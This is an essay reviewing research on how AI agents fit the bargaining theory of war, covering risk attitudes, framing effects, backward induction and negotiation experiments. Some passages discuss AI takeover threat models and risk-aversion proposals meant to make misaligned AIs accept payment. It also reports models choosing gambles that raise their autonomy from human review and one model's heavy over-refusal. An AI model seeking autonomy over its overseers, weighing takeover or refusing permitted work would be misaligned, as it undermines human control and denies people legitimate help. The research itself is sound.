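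Early mistakes can also become entrenched over long tasks. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found that in 13 of them the agent kept repeating invalid actions after explicit feedback that the actions had failed. *UltraHorizon* (2025) reports that agents held on to their first assumptions, and that GLM-4.5's output became steadily less varied as its runs went on. In a crisis, this behavior could have the same effect as escalation of commitment, though it differs in that neither set of agents had a past investment to justify.

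Agents also don't reliably notice when a task is going badly. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through programming tasks. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% three quarters of the way through, below its actual success rate of 27%. Its confidence fell at least as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. An agent like this might abandon a sound negotiating position as readily as a hopeless one.

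## How much risk do AI agents accept, and what does that do to the bargaining range?

The bargaining theory assumes that the parties are neutral or averse to risk, because war is a gamble and a settlement is a sure thing. An agent with accurate beliefs can still prefer war to every settlement if it likes gambling enough.

### How a taste for risk closes the range

Suppose two equally strong sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each would win a war with probability 0.5, and war reduces each side's utility by 0.1. Each side values a share x of the prize at x to the power a. Whatever a is, the whole prize is worth 1 and getting none of it is worth 0, so war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side. A side will settle for any share that it values at 0.4 or more.

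| a | Attitude to risk | Smallest share each side accepts | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Averse | 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| 1 | Neutral | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 1.32 | Mildly seeking | 0.50 | 0.50 only |
| 2 | Seeking | 0.63 | None |

With a = 2, half the prize is worth 0.25, so both sides would rather fight than split it equally. There is no bargaining range left once a reaches about 1.32.

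The two sides can have different attitudes to risk. A side with a = 2 needs at least 0.63, which leaves too little for a risk-neutral opponent (a = 1), who needs 0.40. An opponent with a = 0.5 needs only 0.16, so those two can settle, on terms that favour the risk-seeking side. One cautious side can therefore be enough to keep the peace, but it gets a smaller share, which gives a principal some reason to want a bolder agent. Raising a from 1 to 1.2 raises the agent's minimum from 0.40 to 0.47 and still leaves room for a deal with a risk-neutral opponent.

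### Which goals make an agent cautious?

An agent's attitude to risk depends partly on what it wants resources for. If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and can always turn a dollar into the same number of paperclips, it is neutral about risk in dollars. If it can satisfy its goal with few resources, extra resources add little and it will be averse to risk.

Some goals have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent needs 0.7 of a computing cluster to finish a job, and any smaller share is useless to it. It will prefer war, worth 0.4, to every split that gives it less than 0.7, and two such agents have no bargaining range. A principal could accidentally create this situation by threatening to shut down an agent that misses a target. The agent would then resemble the unpopular leader who gambles on a war to save his position. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) studies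 the conditions under which agents facing such survival pressure become risk-seeking or risk-averse against their principals' wishes.

*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) applied this reasoning to AI systems that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. Such a system would compare what it could get by cooperating with what it would get from winning or losing a conflict, so a lower chance of winning makes conflict less attractive. Shulman suggested building systems whose demands people could easily satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between the rewards of cooperation and of victory.

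Shulman argues in the conference abstract *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that most goals, apart from a narrow class of exceptions, lead to risk aversion over resources. A risk-averse AI would accept a credible offer unless it was almost certain to win. The argument is reassuring only if the exceptions are also rare among the systems that developers build.

### Proposals to train agents to avoid risk

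In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill propose that developers train AI systems to be averse to risk. They are concerned about an AI that has acquired a goal its developers did not intend and believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it is neutral about risk, people would have to offer it more than half the universe's resources to keep it from trying, and it might not believe the offer.

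Thornley and MacAskill suggest aiming for the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility rises quickly at first, then flattens out and never exceeds 1, so a 50% chance of owning the universe is worth at most 0.5. If the AI sees a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it, an offer of about $394, or about 10 cents a day if paid as a wage, is enough to make it cooperate.

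The exact degree of risk aversion matters less than one might expect. An AI with an exponent 10,000 times smaller is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but would still cooperate for about $3.94 million. The smallest share either AI would accept is close to zero, so the bargaining range covers nearly the whole prize.

Thornley and MacAskill answer several objections:

- A very powerful AI may be almost certain that it would win. They accept that payment cannot restrain it unless it thinks payment is even more likely. But earlier, weaker systems would be less certain, and could help to make later ones safe.
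- Criminals or other AIs could bribe an agent that is so cheap to satisfy. They reply that the agent would care more about whether an offer is credible than about its size, and its developers could build a record of paying.
- The agent might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of what it regards as a catastrophe. They think payment solves much of this problem but not all of it, and advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare.
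- A sophisticated agent might reason its way out of preferring $394 to a slightly smaller chance of the universe. They reply that these preferences satisfy all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the usual money pumps give it no reason to change.

The last reply seems right, so an agent could be very cautious and still fit the bargaining theory as well as a risk-neutral agent. The proposal looks less attractive for agents that bargain with each other. In the example above, a neutral opponent that makes a final demand could push an agent with a = 0.5 down to 0.16 of the prize, so firms would have a commercial reason to avoid such agents. Thornley and MacAskill answer that the risk aversion would apply to the agent's own resources. A principal could still design the agent's pay so that it bargains neutrally with the principal's money.

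Developers can't safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to large ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) tested this on the small model Qwen3-8B. Before training, the model chose a safe option called "Cooperate" in about 2% of hypothetical choices with astronomically high stakes. Training on low stakes raised this to about 70% with the best methods. That is a large effect, but a model that still takes the risky option almost a third of the time would be a poor safeguard.

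### How much risk current models accept

Most of the newest models are close to risk-neutral. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (points with no set value) and a sure amount between 5 and 15. A risk-neutral model would switch from the gamble to the sure amount at about 10 tokens, the gamble's average payoff. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The sure amounts rose one token at a time, so 9.49 counts as neutral.

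In the earlier example, two agents that switch at 7.57 tokens (a ≈ 0.71) would have a bargaining range from 0.28 to 0.72, while two risk-neutral agents would have a range from 0.40 to 0.60. So the implied range has narrowed as OpenAI's models have come closer to the risk neutrality assumed in the simplest version of the theory.

However, the bargaining range is not close to disappearing. In the example, it closes only if a model would choose the gamble over a sure 11.8 tokens. In a related test of nine models, the most risk-seeking reliable result was 10.44 tokens, from Llama 4 Maverick when it chose for itself.

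Larger stakes made the leading models more cautious. When a gamble was worth $10 on average, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of that average to avoid the risk. At $10 million, they would give up about 15%. Claude Sonnet 5's figure rose from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from zero to about 8%. This is encouraging because wars are high-stakes gambles. But the tests used only even odds, while a conflict might offer a small chance of an enormous gain. The choices were also hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what agents do.

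The choices give Shulman's claim about goals little support so far. In one scenario, a model chose between making a fixed share of its decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of making 80% or 10% of them that way. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averaged 45% and preferred it to a sure 34%. They treated each increase in autonomy as worth the same as the last. Opus 5 chose the fixed share even when it was only 14%, reasoning that human oversight catches its errors.

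Older models could usually calculate the averages too, but newer models more often ignore the details of the scenario and pick the option with the higher average. This makes newer models easier to predict, but an agent that treats a pension fund or a border dispute as just a lottery may take risks that its principal would not.

### Does safety training make models cautious?

An early experiment suggested that training a model to behave ethically makes it more risk-averse. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained the small model Mistral 7B to be harmless, helpful and honest. The original model mostly described itself as risk-neutral, but after training on all three qualities, 98% of its answers were risk-averse. Telling it to love risk did not easily reverse the change. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025)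 found that ChatGPT 4o and o1-mini were more cautious than the people whose lottery choices they were asked to predict.

Newer results follow no simple rule. Opus 5 was much more risk-averse than the other leading models, while Sonnet 5, from the same developer, was close to risk-neutral in most scenarios. All the leading developers do some safety training, so the difference probably depends on details of that training that outsiders cannot see. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis.

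Caution can also depend on whom a model is choosing for. Five of the nine models in the token test chose differently depending on who would receive the tokens, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for themselves or another AI. Opus 5 switched to the sure amount at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.98 when choosing for a human. An agent like this might settle for less when it represents a human than when it bargains for itself.

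### Do models gamble when they face a loss?

Kahneman and Renshon's list includes risk-seeking in losses, which is part of the prospect theory that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains. A single value of *a* cannot describe such a person, because their attitude to risk depends on the reference point.

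This can eliminate the bargaining range even between people who are cautious about gains. Suppose each side in the example believes that the whole prize is rightfully its own. An equal split is then a sure loss of 0.5. If the pain of a loss is proportional to its square root, that split causes a pain of 0.71. War brings an even chance of losing everything, which causes an average pain of 0.5, plus the cost of 0.1, for a total of 0.6. Both sides would therefore rather fight. With a milder curve than the square root, some bargaining range could remain.

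Models that answer without reasoning first can be much more willing to gamble when a choice is described in terms of losses. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked models to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble in four emergencies. In one, the sure outcome was described either as saving 200 of 600 people or as letting 400 die, which is the same result. All six models chose the sure outcome less often when the prompt described losses, and the drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. The gap was 19 points among students who read little or no extra information before deciding, though this comparison is looser.

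The gap narrowed in all six models when they read two short cards about the options, but most of the cards contained reasons against taking the gamble. With four cards, the gap fell to 4 points for GPT-4.1 but was still 66 points for GPT-4o-mini.

Reasoning seems to remove much of the effect of describing a choice in terms of gains or losses, at least in simple lotteries. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost as if they were maximizing the average payoff, and ignored whether the prompt described gains or losses. Conversational models were highly sensitive to this description, more so than people. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

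Loss aversion, a separate part of prospect theory, also looks weak in language models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated how heavily nine models weighed losses relative to equal gains. The ratios ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in people.

Outside simple lotteries, the evidence is more mixed. Reasoning did not reduce the reversed framing effect that Kraishan found, and *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* found the human pattern even in reasoning models. This may be because reasoning helps most when the prompt gives the exact odds and the model can calculate. Ge and colleagues found that all their models behaved less like payoff calculators when they had to infer the odds from a list of past outcomes, though the change was modest for reasoning models. Governments and firms also rarely know the exact odds of a conflict.

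### What if the attitude changes with the prompt?

Rewording the token gamble or changing its layout barely affected the risk attitudes of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models in this test, and its switching point moved by up to 1.46 tokens. Opus 5.5's refusals depended heavily on the order of the options. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the prompt described the sure option first.

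Instructions about character have larger effects, at least in small, older models. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave models a standard questionnaire about financial risk. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, which counts as average risk tolerance. It scored 44.6 with an aggressive prompt and 15.9 with a cautious one. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most models keep their relative attitude across very different tasks. These findings are compatible because one model can remain bolder than another while a prompt makes both bolder.

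Some models may have no value of *a*. Wang and colleagues fitted many kinds of utility function to models' choices between two lotteries. The best one predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60% of those of a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Guessing would get about half right.

If an agent's attitude to risk depends on a prompt its opponent cannot see, the opponent cannot compute the bargaining range. Suppose A is risk-neutral, and B is risk-averse (a = 0.5) under one prompt and risk-neutral (a = 1) under another. B will let A have up to 0.84 of the prize under the first prompt, but only 0.60 under the second. If the prompts are equally likely, demanding 0.84 gives A an average of 0.62, because half the time B accepts and half the time they fight a war worth 0.40 to A. This is more than the 0.60 A could get safely, so A demands 0.84 and war follows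 half the time.

This resembles war from private information, but it may be harder to prevent. In the usual model, B knows its own limit and could reveal it if it could prove it. Here, B's principal may not know how the agent will respond to the next message, and so may have no fixed limit to reveal. A could buy access to the same model and test it thousands of times, but the results would be reliable only if A could reproduce B's instructions or if those instructions made little difference. With a model as stable as GPT-5.6 Sol appears to be, such tests might reveal B's limit almost exactly. A could then offer barely more than war was worth to B, and B would accept.

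## Do AI agents reason backward from the end of a game?

Theorists solve most models of crisis bargaining by backward induction, starting with the last move. In the basic model of war, B moves last and will accept any offer of at least 0.3, so A demands 0.7.

Now suppose that B can answer A's demand with one final offer, and that the delay hurts neither side. War is worth 0.5 to A, so A would accept a final offer of 0.5. B will therefore refuse any opening demand above 0.5, and A foresees this and demands 0.5. The extra move has shifted the settlement from one end of the bargaining range to the other, although neither side's strength or costs have changed.

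If offers can alternate forever, there is no last move to reason backward from. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that such a game can still have a single solution. *Information Bargaining* (2025) explains that the parties agree immediately and the first proposer has an advantage. If the prize loses 10% of its value for both sides with each round of delay, the first proposer gets about 53%. If it loses 20% for the responder but still 10% for the proposer, the proposer gets about 71%.

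### Human play and a philosophical doubt

People often depart from these solutions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes that people often reject unfair offers. In centipede games, two players take turns either to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot, or to pass. A player using backward induction would stop at the first move, yet fewer than one game in ten ended there in Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's 1992 experiments. To find out why, Eric Johnson and colleagues (2002) ran a three-round bargaining game in which the amount at stake in each round was hidden behind an on-screen box that players opened with a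 mouse. The theoretical prediction was an opening offer of about $1.25 out of $5, but players offered a little over $2. They looked mostly at the first round's amount and sometimes never opened the last round's box, in which case they could not have been reasoning backward from it. After the researchers taught players backward induction, their offers to computerised opponents came close to the prediction.

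There is also philosophical doubt about whether rational players should reason backward from the end of a game. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) used a centipede game with six decisions. The first player can stop immediately for 30 points, which leaves the second player 10. If everyone passes until the last decision, the second player can stop for 180, which leaves the first player 60. The first player should therefore stop one move earlier, for 150, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier move, back to the start.

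To choose the first move, however, the first player has to predict what a rational opponent would do after a pass. If rational players never pass, that opponent has just seen something the theory rules out. The opponent might conclude that the first player tends to pass, and pass too in the hope of stopping later for 120, which would make the first pass a good move. The usual reply is that the opponent should treat the pass as a slip that reveals nothing about later moves, but rationality doesn't require this. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) makes the related point that, in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the usual justification of equilibrium play assumes not only that players are rational but that they know each other's beliefs and rationality, which is a much stronger assumption.

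This doubt matters little in the basic model of war, where A has to predict only one decision, which B can make by comparing two numbers. It matters more in games with many moves.

### Attack or do nothing

Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford tested AI agents on a longer game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each period, the agents choose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent's best outcome is to attack while the other does nothing. Its second best is for both to do nothing, its third is for both to attack, and its worst is to do nothing while the other attacks.

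GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games in each of four conditions, for 320 games in total. Every game stopped after ten periods if nobody attacked, but the agents knew this in only one condition. The table shows the share of games that ended in war.

| Model | Two agents, unknown length | Three agents | Two agents with public messages | Two agents, known ten-period limit | All games |
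|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 30% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% | 100% | 32.5% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 42.5% | 100% | 72.2% |

The known limit had the clearest effect on Sonnet, which went from no wars to war in every game. The other three models already fought in most games without it, so the limit could not add many wars.

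An early attack is weak evidence of backward induction. With a known limit, 60 of the 80 wars began in period 1 and only one began in period 10, which is consistent with reasoning all the way back from the end. But 51 of the 52 wars in the first condition also began in period 1, when the agents had no known end to reason from. GPT-5 explained one of those attacks as a way to avoid the worst outcome.

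The agents' written reasoning is more informative. Gemini wrote "I will use backward induction" and worked back from period 10 to period 1. Chupilkin used recurring phrases to classify each entry by its main argument, which was backward induction in 27.3% of entries when the limit was known, compared with 1.2% in the first condition.

The 27.3% is a share of entries and doesn't measure how many of the wars backward induction led to. Each agent wrote one entry per period, so a game that ended in period 1 produced only two entries, while a long peace produced many. By Chupilkin's averages, the 60 games that ended immediately account for only about 28% of the entries in this condition. Backward induction could have been the main argument in nearly all of those games or in few of them.

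### Should a known end lead to war immediately?

The agents' instructions ranked the four outcomes without giving them numbers, and the correct strategy depends on what the ranking means. Suppose the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst. In period 10, attacking is better whatever the other agent does, so both attack and each gets 2.

If only the final outcome counts, players who reason backward will attack in the first period. In period 9, attacking a peaceful opponent yields 4, while waiting leads to a mutual attack worth 2. If the opponent attacks, attacking yields 2 and waiting yields 1. Both players therefore attack in period 9, and the same argument applies to every earlier period.

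If agents collect a payoff in every period, restraint can last. Two agents that hold back in period 9 get 3 each, then 2 each in period 10, for a total of 5. An agent that instead attacks a peaceful opponent in period 9 gets 4, and the game ends. Holding back is therefore the best response to an opponent that holds back, so keeping the peace for nine periods is an equilibrium, and each agent earns 29. Attacking each other in period 1 is also an equilibrium, in which each earns 2, because an agent that expects an attack does best to attack.

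War comes by period 10 on either reading, so the 100% war rate cannot show which one the agents adopted. The many attacks in period 1 fit the final-outcome reading better, but the other reading allows them too. Even if payoffs add up across periods, the ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine whether restraint can last. With values of 4, 3, 0 and −1, holding back in period 9 yields a total of 3 and attacking yields 4, so reasoning backward again leads to an attack at the start.

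In an ordinary repeated game, cooperation breaks down from the last round backward, even though players accumulate payoffs over the rounds. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives the standard proof for a game in which players decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help others. The proof works because a player's choice in one round does not affect what they can expect to earn later. In Chupilkin's game, however, a player who attacks gives up all later payoffs.

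The prompt for the first condition, printed in the paper's annex, slightly favours the reading in which payoffs add up. It describes a "repeated strategic game" and ranks outcomes by what the agents do in a single period, but it does not mention a total or explain when agents receive their payoffs.

The models interpreted the game in both ways. In a game of unknown length, Sonnet argued against giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" for a single best one, which makes sense only if payoffs add up. When Gemini knew the limit, it concluded that only attacking from the start was consistent with backward induction. That conclusion is wrong if payoffs add up and the values are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Gemini may have assumed that only the final outcome counted, or recalled the textbook result for ordinary repeated games without checking that it applied.

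### Recalling the answer or working it out

Two studies suggest that models sometimes react to how a prompt describes a game's length without reasoning about its end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models, which are small and fairly old, in a game where four players contribute to a shared pot. The models contributed more when the prompt described the game as indefinite rather than finite. But they did not contribute less in a round that the prompt identified as the last, where backward induction has to start. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that models cooperated more when the prompt described an infinite game, even when the chance of another round was zero.

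Playing the equilibrium move is also weak evidence that a model found it by reasoning backward. Saponara and colleagues gave their centipede game to eight models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B stopped at most decisions, as backward induction prescribes. However, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B passed a rules-comprehension test less than 23% of the time. A player who looks only one move ahead and expects the other player to stop will also stop, without reasoning back from the end of the game.

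The other models varied widely. In a version where the last pass leads to an equal split, GPT-5.1 passed at every decision, but its successor GPT-5.4 stopped from the third decision onward. The equal split made people cooperate more than an ending that gave both players nothing did, but most models behaved much the same in both versions.

Newer models that reason before answering can plan ahead in games they have not seen. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated new card games with betting and solved 27 of them exactly. Five leading models broke even against perfect play, and GPT-6 Astra made no costly error in 99.1% of its decisions. Strong models beat weak ones by the widest margin in games where the best move depends heavily on what happens later.

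In these betting games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so we can't learn much about restraint from the results. But they strongly suggest that the best models can reason through several moves. An agent can also leave the calculation to a conventional program. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a bargaining agent in which a solver chooses the offers and a language model writes the messages.

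### Opponents who do not follow the theory

An agent that can reason backward may still do better by departing from the textbook solution, because many opponents don't follow it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round games and told them the number of rounds. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Backward induction prescribes defection in every round. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated, averaged over several similar games.

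| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

In experiments with people, 10% to 20% typically cooperate in the final round. Only GPT-5 Nano behaved roughly as backward induction prescribes. Its choices also depended little on what its opponents did, so it may have been treating each round as a separate game.

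Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round but did not carry the reasoning back to earlier rounds. Defecting only at the end can be the better strategy. The three larger models in the table played only against simple programs, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points, compared with 14 for defecting in all ten.

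Gemini's pattern could be an equilibrium. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that rational players may cooperate until near the end if there is a small chance that one of them is a tit-for-tat player. The same argument can't explain why Opus 4.6 often cooperated in the last round, where cooperating against tit-for-tat earns 2 points less than defecting. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models value cooperation for its own sake, but cannot rule out that they don't apply backward induction here.

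Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 58.9% of final rounds in this study, whereas every game with a known limit between Sonnet agents in Chupilkin's study ended in war. The two results conflict less than they seem, because one attacker is enough to start a war. If two agents each hold back 58.9% of the time, independently, both hold back only about 35% of the time. A victim in the prisoner's dilemma can also retaliate in the next round, while an attack in Chupilkin's game is final.

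Results from ultimatum games are another reason for agents not to assume that the other side will follow the theory. In Affonso's tests, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the money, while the human average is about 40%. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies have found that models also reject low offers unless told to act purely as maximisers. In the basic model of war, A could not safely demand 0.7 from an agent that rejects low offers.

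Models may also overestimate how far other players reason. In a game where the winner is whoever guesses closest to two-thirds of the average guess, the equilibrium is zero. Teo cites a 2025 study in which leading models guessed about 18 and people about 37. If the average is 37, the best guess is about 25, so the models would have guessed too low against people.

Leading models do adapt when they know how an opponent plays. Shadarevian and colleagues had them play against programs in five of the solved games. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded almost optimally when they could read the opponent's program. When they couldn't, GPT-5.4 scored 81% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71%, on a scale where 100% is the best possible response and 0% is the worst.

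### When a closer fit means more war

In Chupilkin's experiment, agents fought more when they behaved more as the textbook predicts. Sonnet kept the peace in every two-agent game of unknown length but in none with a known limit. If only the final outcome counts, two agents that follow the theory get 2 each, less than the 3 each they would get by never attacking.

These wars are consistent with the bargaining theory because they result from a commitment problem. Like Fearon's gunslingers, both agents would prefer peace to a mutual attack, but neither can credibly promise not to attack in the last period. Public messages reduced the number of wars when the game's length was unknown, but Chupilkin did not test messages in games of known length, where promises should be harder to believe.

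The agents in this game also have nothing to offer each other, so backward induction cannot lead them to a settlement. In Rubinstein's game, the same kind of reasoning leads to immediate agreement if both sides use it.

A player who reasons backward from the end of a game can miss deals when the other side doesn't. For *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aglan (2026) built a rule-based program that bargained over a shrinking pot against a mix of people and AI agents, then replayed thousands of its games with different strategies. A version that relied only on equilibrium calculations failed to reach a deal in about a third of the replays. The version they had fitted to how opponents actually played failed in at most 0.15%. The replayed opponents could not adapt to the new strategy, so the true gap may be smaller.

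The AI opponents responded to the cost of delay, but much less than the theory predicts. In one set of games with a known deadline, Srivastava and Aglan estimated that the least a typical AI agent would accept was 28% of the pot if each round of delay cost it 20%, and about 51% if delay cost it nothing. Rubinstein's formula, which assumes no deadline, gives 17% and 100%. A program that offered impatient agents 17% would therefore often be refused.

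## How close do AI agents come to the theory's predictions when they bargain?

In most of the games described so far, both sides knew what was at stake. When one side has private information, its behaviour is harder to check against the theory. If B refuses an offer of 0.3 of the prize, an observer who doesn't know B's cost of fighting can't tell whether B made a mistake.

An experimenter can solve this problem by setting the payoffs, including the secret ones. Someone must also have solved the game. When players have secrets, that usually means finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side also revises its beliefs sensibly after every offer. Finally, the agents must play many times, because the theory often predicts only how likely an outcome is. In the basic model, for example, A's demand of 0.9 leads to war 30% of the time, so one war or one settlement is little evidence for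 or against the theory. Nearly all the tests that come close to meeting these conditions involve buying and selling.

### Why perfect bargainers would miss some deals

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that even perfect bargainers who get no subsidy will miss some worthwhile deals if each knows only its own limit and can't be sure that such a deal exists. This happens because each side gains by misstating its limit. Yang and Nyarko (2026) explain in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that buyers understate what they would pay and sellers overstate what they need.

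Suppose a painting is worth between $0 and $100 to both a buyer and a seller, with every amount equally likely for each. Each writes down a price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In the best equilibrium, a seller who values the painting at $51 asks for $59, and a buyer who values it at $70 bids $55. They don't trade, although both would gain from trading at $60. Buyers and sellers trade only if the buyer values the painting at least $25 more than the seller does. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable, so they lose only 16% of the possible gains. No other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better on average.

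If both sides know from the start that a profitable deal exists, the theorem does not apply. A 95% agreement rate would therefore fall short of perfect play in some games and exceed what self-interested bargainers could achieve in others.

### A supply contract with a secret

Liang and Xu made the most complete comparison of AI agents' bargaining with a solved equilibrium. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer can resell it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers the two equally likely. The players take turns proposing an order size and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and earn nothing if they fail to agree. Each round of delay shrinks both sides' profits by 10%, 30% or 60%, depending on the version of the game. The prompts gave both sides all of this information, except that only the buyer was told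 the average demand, and did not suggest a strategy.

A profitable contract always exists here, so perfect bargainers would agree every time. If the buyer opens, they agree immediately. If the seller opens, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer will accept, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

Nine models played 9,840 negotiations. The table divides the models into three tiers, with one model each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In 2,160 of the negotiations, a model faced a copy of itself, and the two agreed 98.9% of the time. They captured 95.4% of the possible surplus (the two sides' combined profit) before counting delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and when profits shrank with each round, they lost 21% to 34% of the surplus to delay.

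| | Agreement | Surplus before delay | Rounds | Surplus after delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 1.25 | 96.4% | 0% |

The strongest models wrote much better contracts than the weakest, but they took longer, and because the game shrank profits as bargaining went on, the delay wiped out their whole advantage. That shrinkage was artificial, since a round took the models only seconds. When Liang and Xu removed it, the models took 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39 and captured about the same surplus. Slow bargaining would matter only where delay itself does harm, as in a strike or a military standoff.

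Opening offers explain part of the delay. Buyers who opened asked for an average of 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low, close to the best orders of 80 and 40. Sellers who opened proposed about 60, the average of those two orders. An order of 60 suits neither kind of buyer, and it gives a high-demand buyer no particular reason to reveal that its demand is high. The sellers seem to have averaged the two orders instead of reasoning strategically.

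Some of the delay was hard bargaining. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, it held out longer than GPT-5-mini did when selling to GPT-5.2, and it earned $931 on average compared with GPT-5-mini's $680. Holding out can be the right choice against an opponent that gives in, even if the equilibrium doesn't include that delay.

The loss-making contracts look more like plain errors. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that did not reason before answering, accounted for nearly all of them. In about four cases out of five, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from resale. But when the strongest models negotiated with each other instead of with copies of themselves, Qwen3-Max was the seller in three loss-making contracts out of 1,440 negotiations.

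### Who gets the surplus?

In Rubinstein's theory, the more patient side gets more. When each round of delay reduced the buyer's payoff by 60% and the seller's by 10%, the buyer's equilibrium share of the surplus was about 13%, but buyers played by the models got 40%. With the rates reversed, the buyer's equilibrium share was 91%, and the models got 71%. The more patient side did get more, but all nine models stayed closer to an equal split than the theory predicts. An agent that insisted on its equilibrium share against such opponents would often be refused. Srivastava and Aglan allowed for such refusals in their bargaining program, which never offered less than 37% of the pot to an opponent known to be human or less than 26% to one known to be an AI agent.

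Patience still had the most influence of the four factors Liang and Xu compared. The others were the buyer's demand, the model's tier and who moved first. Together the four explained only about 15% of the variation in the division, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained part. The remaining 85% or so came from chance and from differences between models that the tiers don't capture.

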